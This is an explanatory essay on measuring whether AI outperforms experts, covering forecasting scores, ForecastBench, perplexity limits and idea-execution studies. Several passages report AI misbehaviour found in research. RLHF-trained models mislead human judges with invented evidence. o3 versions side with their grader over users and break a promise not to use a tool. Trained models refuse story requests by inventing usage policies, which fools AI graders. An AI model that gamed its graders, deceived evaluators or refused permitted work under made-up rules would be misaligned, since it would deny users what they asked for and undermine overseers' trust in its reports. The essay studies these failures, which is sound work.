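*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on human judges. The researchers used tasks with known answers to compare approval with correctness. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write tests and run it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

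Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model built for the task and the other with a reward model built from general human preferences. For programming, they had too few human verdicts, so they simulated approval by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests. In all three experiments, approval rose but correctness barely changed.

| Training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
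|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators' errors did not come from laziness. The model trained on reading questions had become better at inventing plausible evidence and keeping its argument consistent. The programming model's code had become harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

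In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed the experiment. They had set out to build on Wen's code and noticed that the trained reading model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not see the passage. When a model cannot find the right answer and its judge cannot recognise it, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

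Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used general preferences, this time with a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the harmful pattern disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although about a third of its prompts had also lost text.

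In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that many developers shorten texts and that withholding the passage imitates a person with no time to read it. Their reply is somewhat persuasive for expert evaluation, since an expert judging work beyond her level also lacks what she needs to check it. But Wen's reading model usually could not determine the right answer, while a model better than the experts often would. The results with human judges still show that people can become worse at judging a model after it is trained on approval, a risk that Chandna and colleagues accept in principle. They are poor evidence of how often or how strongly ordinary training has this effect.

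### Working for the grader

A model might go further and work out what its grader wants. Its behaviour would reveal this only when the grader and the user wanted different things. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts for versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

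The researchers gave copies of the model false beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. One copy learned, for example, that OpenAI's automated grader rewards one way of building a list in Python while users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy then leaned towards the method it believed the grader rewarded, the difference between their code measured the grader's influence. The documents covered both the grader and users because, in earlier trials, models that learned only what one party wanted tended to assume that others wanted it too.

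Across 14 coding evaluations, later model versions sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. The models' choices changed little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, then faced a task it could finish only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its training documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted tasks finished. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

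Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models they already knew to favor a particular party. It identified the right party in most cases, but often failed for a model trained to please users. It also flagged a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained it. The grader's influence on that model's style rose from 33 percentage points before the training to 86 after it. However, the main evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and safety training might have changed the results.

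*Physics of RL* offers a hypothesis for why a model would learn something so general. In its simplified mathematical model, more varied training favours reasoning about reward over habits that suit only one kind of task. Whatever the cause, a blind comparison is a poor way to detect this behaviour. A model that writes a legal memo for the grader may produce the same memo as one that writes for the client, as long as the grader can see everything the client needs.

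### Whether expertise protects judges

Experts should be harder to fool, since they can check more of the work. In the machine translation dispute, professional translators were better than non-experts at distinguishing human from machine translations, which gives this some support. But that system had not been trained on their approval, so the result is weak evidence of how experts would do against a model that had. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' ability and list this as a limitation. Their programmers could run the code, yet nine of the ten made more errors after the model's training. The programmers approved fewer wrong answers than the readers did, but the tasks were too different to attribute this to expertise.

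The closest experiment varied the ability of AI graders. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the verdicts of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference standard and trained smaller graders to match them. Some graders gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. On a fixed set of answers, both kinds agreed with the large model about equally well.

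The two kinds of grader had very different effects when Liu and colleagues used them to train other models. With the graders that scored without reasoning, the trained model's scores from its own grader kept rising, but its scores from the large model eventually fell. With the graders that reasoned, both scores rose, but the trained model achieved this by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and adding a note saying the refusal was appropriate. On a creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1, these refusals won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though a person who had asked for a story would see at once that there wasn't one.

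The stronger graders did not prevent exploitation, and they made it harder to detect, because the trick also worked on the graders meant to check the result. Liu and colleagues did not test people, who might share fewer weaknesses with AI graders than AI graders share with each other. Errors also don't always become subtler with training. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a model that learned to argue cases from a list of evidence. As training continued, its fabrications became easier to identify, though the model itself got worse at recognising them. An expert with time to compare each claim with the evidence would catch many of them.

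The selection argument suggests that experts will be misled less than lay judges, but still misled. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 answers, suppose experts are immune to three quarters of the variance in appeal that sways lay judges. If the developer selects by lay approval, the chosen answer is 1.8 points better than average. Lay judges think it is 3.5 points better and experts think it is 2.2, so the experts are much closer to the truth. If the developer selects by expert approval instead, the real gain rises to 2.2 points, but the experts now see a gain of 2.8. This is still too high by a quarter, and there may be no better-informed group to correct it.

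### Improvement on tests with objective answers

Models trained on approval have also improved at tasks with definite answers, which is hard to explain if they have learned only to please. Judges often prefer better work, so training on their preferences often improves the work. Chandna and colleagues' reading model gained 23 percentage points in accuracy from a reward model built on general human preferences. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality also rose for some time before it fell.

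Gains on objective tests do not show that a model's whole lead over experts is real. In the equal-variance example, a model would improve on every objective test, but its judges would still think it had improved twice as much as it had. Tests with definite answers also tend to cover work that someone can check, where an answer's appeal is least likely to mislead judges. Developers now train many models directly on automatically checked answers, so a better score in mathematics may not come from training on judges' approval at all.

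A more informative test compares the rise in approval with the rise in correctness on the same tasks, as Wen and colleagues did. If approval rises by ten points and correctness by eight, most of the gain in approval probably reflects better answers. That ratio might not hold for a research plan or a legal strategy, where judges can check less of the work and are probably swayed more by how appealing it is.

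## Predictions scored by what happened

Forecasts can be checked against what happens. If a model puts the chance that a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days at 20% and her doctor puts it at 60%, the outcome will show whose forecast was closer, regardless of whose reasoning was more persuasive. Scoring forecasts this way puts numbers on the track records that Goldman trusts most. It requires a question with a deadline and a rule for what counts as "yes", probabilities that both sides record before the event, and a formula that scores each probability against the outcome. People still choose the questions and sometimes argue about whether an event met the rule, but they don't have to recognise which forecasts are good. A model can therefore score well above every expert, which an answer key written by those experts would not allow.

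A bad scoring formula rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, and her penalty is the distance between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her average penalty is 0.42 if she announces 70%, but only 0.30 if she announces 100%. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster expects her best score when she reports the probability she believes.

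The most common proper rule for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared distance between forecasts $f_i$ and outcomes $o_i$:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecaster announces $f$, her expected score on a question is

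$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Nobody can avoid the second term, because the event is uncertain. The first term is zero when $f = p$. Being ten percentage points off on every question adds 0.01 to the score. Here are three invented questions:

| Question | Outcome | Model's forecast | Expert's forecast | Model's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the drug trial report a benefit? | Yes | 90% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
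| Will the bill pass this year? | No | 60% | 30% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Will the volcano erupt this month? | No | 20% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | | 0.137 | 0.063 |

The expert wins easily, but the model would have won if the bill had passed. The model's 60% forecast on that question added more to its penalty than its other five forecasts combined.

Another proper rule, the *logarithmic score*, gives the forecaster a penalty of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability she gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who gave 1% to an event that happened gets twice the penalty of someone who gave it 10%, while their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81.

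### How many questions a claim needs

To compare two forecasters, an analyst gives both the same questions and takes the difference between their scores on each. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of those differences and $\delta$ the true average difference. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent questions has to be about

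$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes $(2.8 \times 0.15 / 0.01)^2$, or about 1,760 questions. Doubling the difference always cuts the number of questions to a quarter, so detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 440.

The questions also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. Twenty questions about share prices on the same Friday might all depend on one announcement. If questions come in groups of $m$ and the score differences within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the analyst has to divide the number of questions by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. At a correlation of 0.1, 2,000 questions in groups of 20 provide about as much information as 690 independent ones.

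### Choosing the top expert before the test

Luck also affects who counts as the best expert. If 100 equally good experts each answer 200 questions, with the same standard deviation of 0.15 per question around the group's average, the top scorer will be about 0.027 ahead of that average by luck alone. This lead is larger than most of the real differences in this section, and it will probably vanish on the next 200 questions.

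Some experts are better than others, and the formula for the share of a judge's score that comes from quality also gives the share of a lead that comes from skill. If true skill varies between experts with a standard deviation of 0.01, slightly less than half of the leader's apparent advantage comes from skill.

To compare a model with the top expert, a study should therefore pick that person from earlier results and then test both on new questions. If it picks whoever scored best after the outcomes are known, it compares the model with an expert's skill plus unusually good luck. The same error can overstate an AI system's skill when a company enters 30 versions and reports the best one.

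### ForecastBench in 2026

ForecastBench is an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The human score is based on the superforecasters' median forecast, so a system can beat it without beating the best individual. Some questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Software generates the others from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts.

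When the contest began, superforecasters clearly beat the best model on a sample of 200 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* later reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 against 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and it projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

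The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise 41% of the time. The corresponding figures were about 15% for xAI's two entries and 14% for Google DeepMind's. Cassi was also the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events and give less advantage to whoever can look up the most data.

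These numbers are weak evidence of equality. They show no significant difference, which was also Microsoft's lenient definition of parity in translation. Stronger evidence would be a confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely within a margin chosen beforehand, such as 0.01. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says the results fit parity better than superiority.

The contest also has an early leaderboard that lists systems once 225 database questions have resolved. With a standard deviation of 0.15, a test of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.028 or more. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes a similar earlier lead that shrank after more questions had resolved, from four Google DeepMind models above the superforecasters in March to one in April.

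Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, also objects to the human baseline. The superforecasters answered questions only once, in 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different ones since. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, argues that the systems are therefore being compared with a snapshot of human performance. ForecastBench tries to make the scores comparable by adjusting for each question's difficulty. Roughly, if superforecasters beat a reference system by 0.05 on the 2024 questions and a new model beats it by 0.05 on the 2026 questions, the two are rated level. But a reference system that learned nothing after 2024 might do worse on the 2026 questions only because its knowledge is out of date. The questions would then look harder than they are, and the new model would look better than it is. The institute acknowledges that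 the comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026.

Some of the superforecasters raised the problem of repeated attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who pointed out that, with new entries every two weeks, an AI will eventually pass the human mark by chance.

The choice of scale changes how large a gap looks. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench now reports a "Brier Index" on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The published figures fit the formula $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, where $B$ is the Brier score. In the spring, Good Judgment put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 and the best AI's at 0.059, and described the AI's error as about 50% larger. On the index, those scores are roughly 80 and 76. When Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human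 superforecaster range* described models as close behind the superforecasters, the human index across all questions was 69.3, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.094.

### Copying the market

Market questions are a flawed test because a forecaster can do well on them by repeating the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared entrants with the price they were given with each question. By August 11, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions had done worse than the price. None had beaten it after a correction for running 527 tests. A Cassi system and the superforecaster median came closest.

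In its simplest form, the correction requires a result that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tries, so a forecaster with a small real advantage could easily fail. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a June preprint from a group called Vaticinus Research, instead tests whether a forecast contains anything useful that the market price lacks. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the models added almost nothing to the price, and newer, larger models added no more than older ones. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models did.

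These findings are compatible, since a forecaster can know things the market doesn't and still make enough other mistakes to score worse than the market price. But a single round from 2024 is weak evidence about people, and the preprint came out before the July announcement.

Other contests have also produced close results from small samples. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI has caught up with superforecasters, discusses a system called AIA Forecaster that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111. The questions had already resolved when the system answered them, so its searches could have returned later articles that revealed the outcome. The developers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results. With a standard deviation of 0.15, confirming a difference of 0.003 would take 19,600 independent questions. The system also forecast 64 open markets in August 2025,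 too few to distinguish it from the market consensus.

The review adds that claims of parity conflicted with the standings at the time on ForecastBench and on FutureEval, the forecasting site Metaculus's contest for AI forecasters. In Metaculus's results for the second quarter of 2025, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by a margin that chance was unlikely to produce.

### Hurricane tracks

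Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every few hours and learn the answer within days. Hurricane track forecasts are scored by the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the 2026 season through September 6. Its advantage reached 30% for forecasts five days ahead. The two were about equally accurate in predicting storm strength.

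The official forecasts come from specialists who consult many models before settling on a track. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), the center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. The model is therefore compared with a team of AI-assisted experts, which is harder to beat than an expert working alone. On average, the forecasters would have predicted tracks more accurately by copying the model, although they may have had only an earlier run of it by their deadlines.

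Part of a season is still a small sample, because few storms last long enough to test many five-day forecasts, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm share most of their errors. AFP also reports a broader result, published in *Nature* in August, that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. That result compares the model with earlier models, not with the center's experts.

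### Predicting the results of research

Scientists also make predictions when they choose which experiment to run, and a few studies have tested whether models predict better. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo and colleagues took abstracts from a neuroscience journal and had specialists write a second version of each with a different but plausible result. Language models picked the real abstract 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists.

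The results were already in print, so the models were not strictly forecasting. Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered passages, without the background and methods, which suggests they were not just detecting awkward editing. The study compared the models with the average expert. A majority vote of nine neuroscientists, each right 63% of the time and with independent errors, would be right about 80% of the time, nearly as often as the models.

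In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models and human experts could predict which of two research ideas would do better in experiments. They used papers published after the underlying model's training data ended. On ideas in language processing, a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained for the task was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the experts. The model was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have read.

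The experts did no better than chance, so beating them required only modest skill. OpenAI's o3, a strong general model at the time, also scored close to chance, which suggests that the extra training made the difference. Nobody would have learned this if a panel of experts had judged the predictions.

### What experts may still know

An expert who scores worse than an algorithm may still have information that would improve the algorithm's predictions. For example, a doctor can see that a patient is frightened and grey in the face, but a risk score calculated from blood tests leaves this out. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such information. The test is relevant to whether people and algorithms can do better together than either can alone. Raghu and others had studied this question, known as *complementarity*, earlier.

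A simplified version of their example shows how this is possible. Let the outcome be $Y = X + U$, where $X$ is equally likely to be 2 or −2 and $U$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The algorithm sees only $X$ and predicts $X$, so its average squared error is 1. The expert sees both, but she notices only whether each is positive or negative, and her judgment includes random noise with a variance of 1:

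$$\hat{Y} = \operatorname{sign}(X) + \operatorname{sign}(U) + \text{noise}.$$

Her average squared error is 2, twice the algorithm's. But subtracting $\operatorname{sign}(X)$ from her prediction leaves a noisy estimate of $U$, and adding half of that estimate to the algorithm's prediction cuts the error to 0.5. A hospital that replaced her with the algorithm because she scored worse would have an error of 1, twice what it could get by using both.

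The null hypothesis of the test is that, once the recorded information $X$ is known, the expert's prediction reveals nothing more about the outcome:

$$H_0: Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X.$$

To test whether an expert uses information that wasn't recorded, an analyst pairs cases whose recorded information is as similar as possible, such as two patients with nearly the same blood results. The analyst then makes many copies of the data and, in each copy, randomly decides for each pair whether to swap the expert's two predictions. If the expert used only the recorded information, the swaps should not make the predictions less accurate on average. If the original predictions fit the outcomes better than almost all the shuffled copies, the expert must have used other information.

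For decisions to admit or discharge, the only pairs that matter are those where the doctor admitted one patient but not the other and only one of them turned out to need a hospital. Suppose the doctor admitted the right patient in 65 of 100 such pairs. If she had only the recorded information, she would do at least that well about twice in a thousand tries. Imperfect matching weakens the result, because a small recorded difference between the two patients might explain the doctor's choice. Alur and colleagues derive a limit on how much this can raise the rate of false alarms.

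They applied the test to emergency patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors' decisions, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors were using information the score lacked. However, admitting a patient may help make that decision look correct if doctors treat admitted patients more readily and treatment counts as proof that a patient needed the hospital.

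The test can also use a model's own prediction as the recorded information, to check whether experts could improve that particular model's predictions. A model can do better than even the best expert without making experts redundant. Experts may have less to add as models gain access to information that only the doctor had before, such as what is said in the consultation and how the patient looks.

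### Training on the past

Waiting to see whether predictions come true is slow, so some researchers propose testing models on discoveries that have already been made. They would train a model only on text from before some date and ask it to find what people discovered later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed using a 1911 cutoff and testing whether the model can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal described the proposal in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026).

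By 1911 much of the material for general relativity was already in print. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry the theory needs. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's laws predict. Einstein published a calculation that year of how far the sun bends starlight, and his figure was about half the correct one. A model that produced the field equations, explained Mercury's orbit and doubled Einstein's figure would have made claims that anyone can now compare with observations.

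The experiment is hard to run. Old books can have modern introductions, library catalogues can misdate them, and a single leaked textbook would spoil the result. The people who write the prompts know the answer and may hint at it unintentionally. They would also have to report every attempt, because if the model proposes 10,000 theories and a physicist picks out the right one, she has done much of the work of finding it.

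There is also very little text from the period by current standards. Ranke-4B, a family of small models from researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere, includes one with a 1913 cutoff, so its training text too should contain nothing about the finished theory of general relativity. The researchers trained it on about 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while today's leading models are trained on many trillions. They built it to study how people of the time thought and wrote, not to make discoveries. If such a model failed to find general relativity, the cause could be its small size or the shortage of training text.

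Success would be astonishing, but it would only show that the model had matched the best physicist of 1911 on one problem, which was chosen because someone later solved it. To surpass him, the model would have to discover something true that physicists still don't know, and someone would then have to check it.

### Perplexity

A measure that developers already use also needs no expert judge. Developers begin training a language model by having it predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Whatever the author actually wrote next serves as the outcome. *Perplexity* is the logarithmic score averaged over $N$ tokens and converted back from logarithms:

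$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i\right),$$

where $q_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as though it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed on November 22 that AI companies use this measure to compare their models and agree on safety standards. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need safeguards before each step up in capability.

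overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The logarithm of perplexity, also called *pretraining loss*, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But the scale does not show which abilities will appear where. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted that.

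Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to basing limits on it because it ignores the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, which is much of what makes models capable. He also argued that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the time to look for better ways to train models.

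OpenAI's models support the first objection. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz observes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so anyone judging by perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between them. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that capability still rises among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, about half as fast as it does among the best open models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models.

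Companies' perplexity scores are also hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, its perplexity on that word is 8. If another splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the whole word's probability is still 1/8, but the perplexity per token is 2. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing perplexity per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Measuring perplexity per character corrects this.

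Deliberate gaming is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. They would want auditors to look for subtler versions of this trick, but they still think a limit on perplexity would do some good.

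Perplexity is even less suited to showing that a model surpasses experts. It measures how well a model predicts what people write, including their mistakes, so a model more accurate than a medical textbook would still have to predict the textbook's errors to get the best score. Text that reports new facts is a partial exception. Luo and colleagues' models identified the real abstract as the version with the lower perplexity, which worked because the real results had come from experiments.

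Next-token prediction also lacks a useful human reference point, which a limit "relative to people" would need. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people were worse at the task than even fairly small models of the time, although those models were far below expert level in medicine or law.

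## Ideas and decisions tested by carrying them out

Scoring a forecast mostly means waiting for the outcome. But a treatment plan has no outcome unless a doctor carries it out, and even then the outcome doesn't show whether the plan was good, because a patient who recovers on the model's plan might also have recovered on the doctor's. Business advice and research proposals have the same problem.

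Let $Y_M$ be a patient's outcome under the model's plan and $Y_D$ her outcome under the doctor's. The model's advantage for her is $Y_M - Y_D$, but nobody can observe both outcomes. Suppose patients are randomly assigned to one plan or the other. Apart from the plan, the two groups then differ only by chance, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the model's average advantage, $E[Y_M - Y_D]$.

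In a trial comparing a model's treatment plans with a doctor's, patients who would get the same plan from both add only noise. Suppose the two agree on 90% of patients, of whom 60% recover. Among the other 10%, 70% recover under the model's plan and 60% under the doctor's. If all patients are randomised, the expected difference in recovery is one percentage point, and the trial needs about 37,500 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Randomising only the patients on whom the two disagree reduces this to about 350 per group, but finding them requires drawing up both plans for about 7,000 patients. The smaller trial also requires doctors to follow plans they would have rejected.

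### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Experts often have to judge research ideas before anyone has tried them, such as when they award grants. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared people's ideas for natural language processing research with those of an AI system. Forty-nine researchers had ten days each to write one proposal for a new way of prompting language models. Each earned $300, and the five whose ideas scored highest won another $1,000.

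The AI system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 4,000 candidate ideas on each of seven topics. Only about 5% remained after it removed near-duplicates, and it ranked those through paired comparisons. A language model then rewrote all the proposals, human and AI, in one style to hide their source. In a small check, experts guessed the source correctly only half the time. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10, and rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

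In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, 19 by people and 24 by the AI. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received an idea at random, so nobody could pick the most promising one. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each produced working code and a paper of at least four pages. Fifty-eight reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

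| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but none of these differences is statistically significant when each project is given one average score. The results therefore show that the AI's lead disappeared, but are only weak evidence that it reversed.

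Reviewers of the untested ideas had often assumed that the proposed methods would work. One wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the actual results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that the first group had mostly overlooked.

Changes that researchers made while carrying out the ideas explain little of the drop, since they made about three per idea in both groups. In six projects based on AI ideas, they replaced a planned evaluation by people with an automatic one, which removed part of those ideas' appeal, but leaving out these projects did not alter the conclusions. How the AI system selected ideas may have contributed more. It kept the top few of roughly 200 distinct ideas per topic, using a ranker that Si and colleagues had chosen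 because it could predict which papers a conference would accept. Such strong selection for reviewers' approval favours ideas that sound good, and training models on approval has a similar effect.

Expert judges still reviewed the finished projects, spending an average of 52.5 minutes on each review. Carrying out the ideas gave them experimental results they could use to score effectiveness, but novelty and excitement remained matters of opinion. An idea that needed a year of work to show its value, or whose merits the field did not yet understand, could have scored badly both before and after it was carried out.

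Even so, the study gives a reason to distrust ratings of untested ideas. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI's ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. The study is weak evidence about current models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and all the ideas concerned prompting. Each researcher in the human group also contributed only one idea, so the human results represent the average expert, not the best one.

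### Cancers that only the AI suspects

In medicine, an expert's opinion often determines whether anyone learns a patient's true condition. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If they find it suspicious, they recall the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. Otherwise, she gets neither. If researchers later run an AI system on the stored images and it flags a woman the radiologists cleared, the researchers can't go back and examine her as she was that day. Unless she develops cancer during the follow-up period, the study counts the flag as a false alarm.

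Epidemiologists call this *verification bias*. It affects *sensitivity*, the share of cancers a reader detects, and *specificity*, the share of healthy women a reader correctly clears. Suppose 100 women have cancer. The radiologists find 70 of the cancers and the AI finds 80, including 60 that both find. Follow-up reveals a fifth of the cancers the radiologists missed: 4 of the 20 that only the AI flagged and 2 of the 10 that neither flagged.

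| | Cancers found | True sensitivity | Known cancers found | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 70 of 100 | 70% | 70 of 76 | 92% |
| AI | 80 of 100 | 80% | 64 of 76 | 84% |

The ranking has reversed, and 16 of the AI's correct detections now count as false alarms. With these numbers, the AI ranks above the radiologists only if follow-up reveals more than half of what they missed.

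Real data show the same effect. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI system on 249,402 Danish screenings. They set it to clear healthy women as often as the first of the two radiologists did. The AI flagged 62.6% of the cancers diagnosed within two years and the first radiologist flagged 63.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the AI found fewer of the cancers that screening had detected (1,156 against 1,252) and three times as many of those that appeared afterwards (117 against 39).

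When Kühl and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screening or up to seven years later, the AI moved ahead of the first readers, with 35.1% against 31.5%. Some of those tumours probably did not exist at the time of the scan, so neither figure is a clean estimate of ability. Most of the first readers also had under five years' experience. The full procedure, with two readers and a third to settle disagreements, had a sensitivity of 74.0% on the two-year count.

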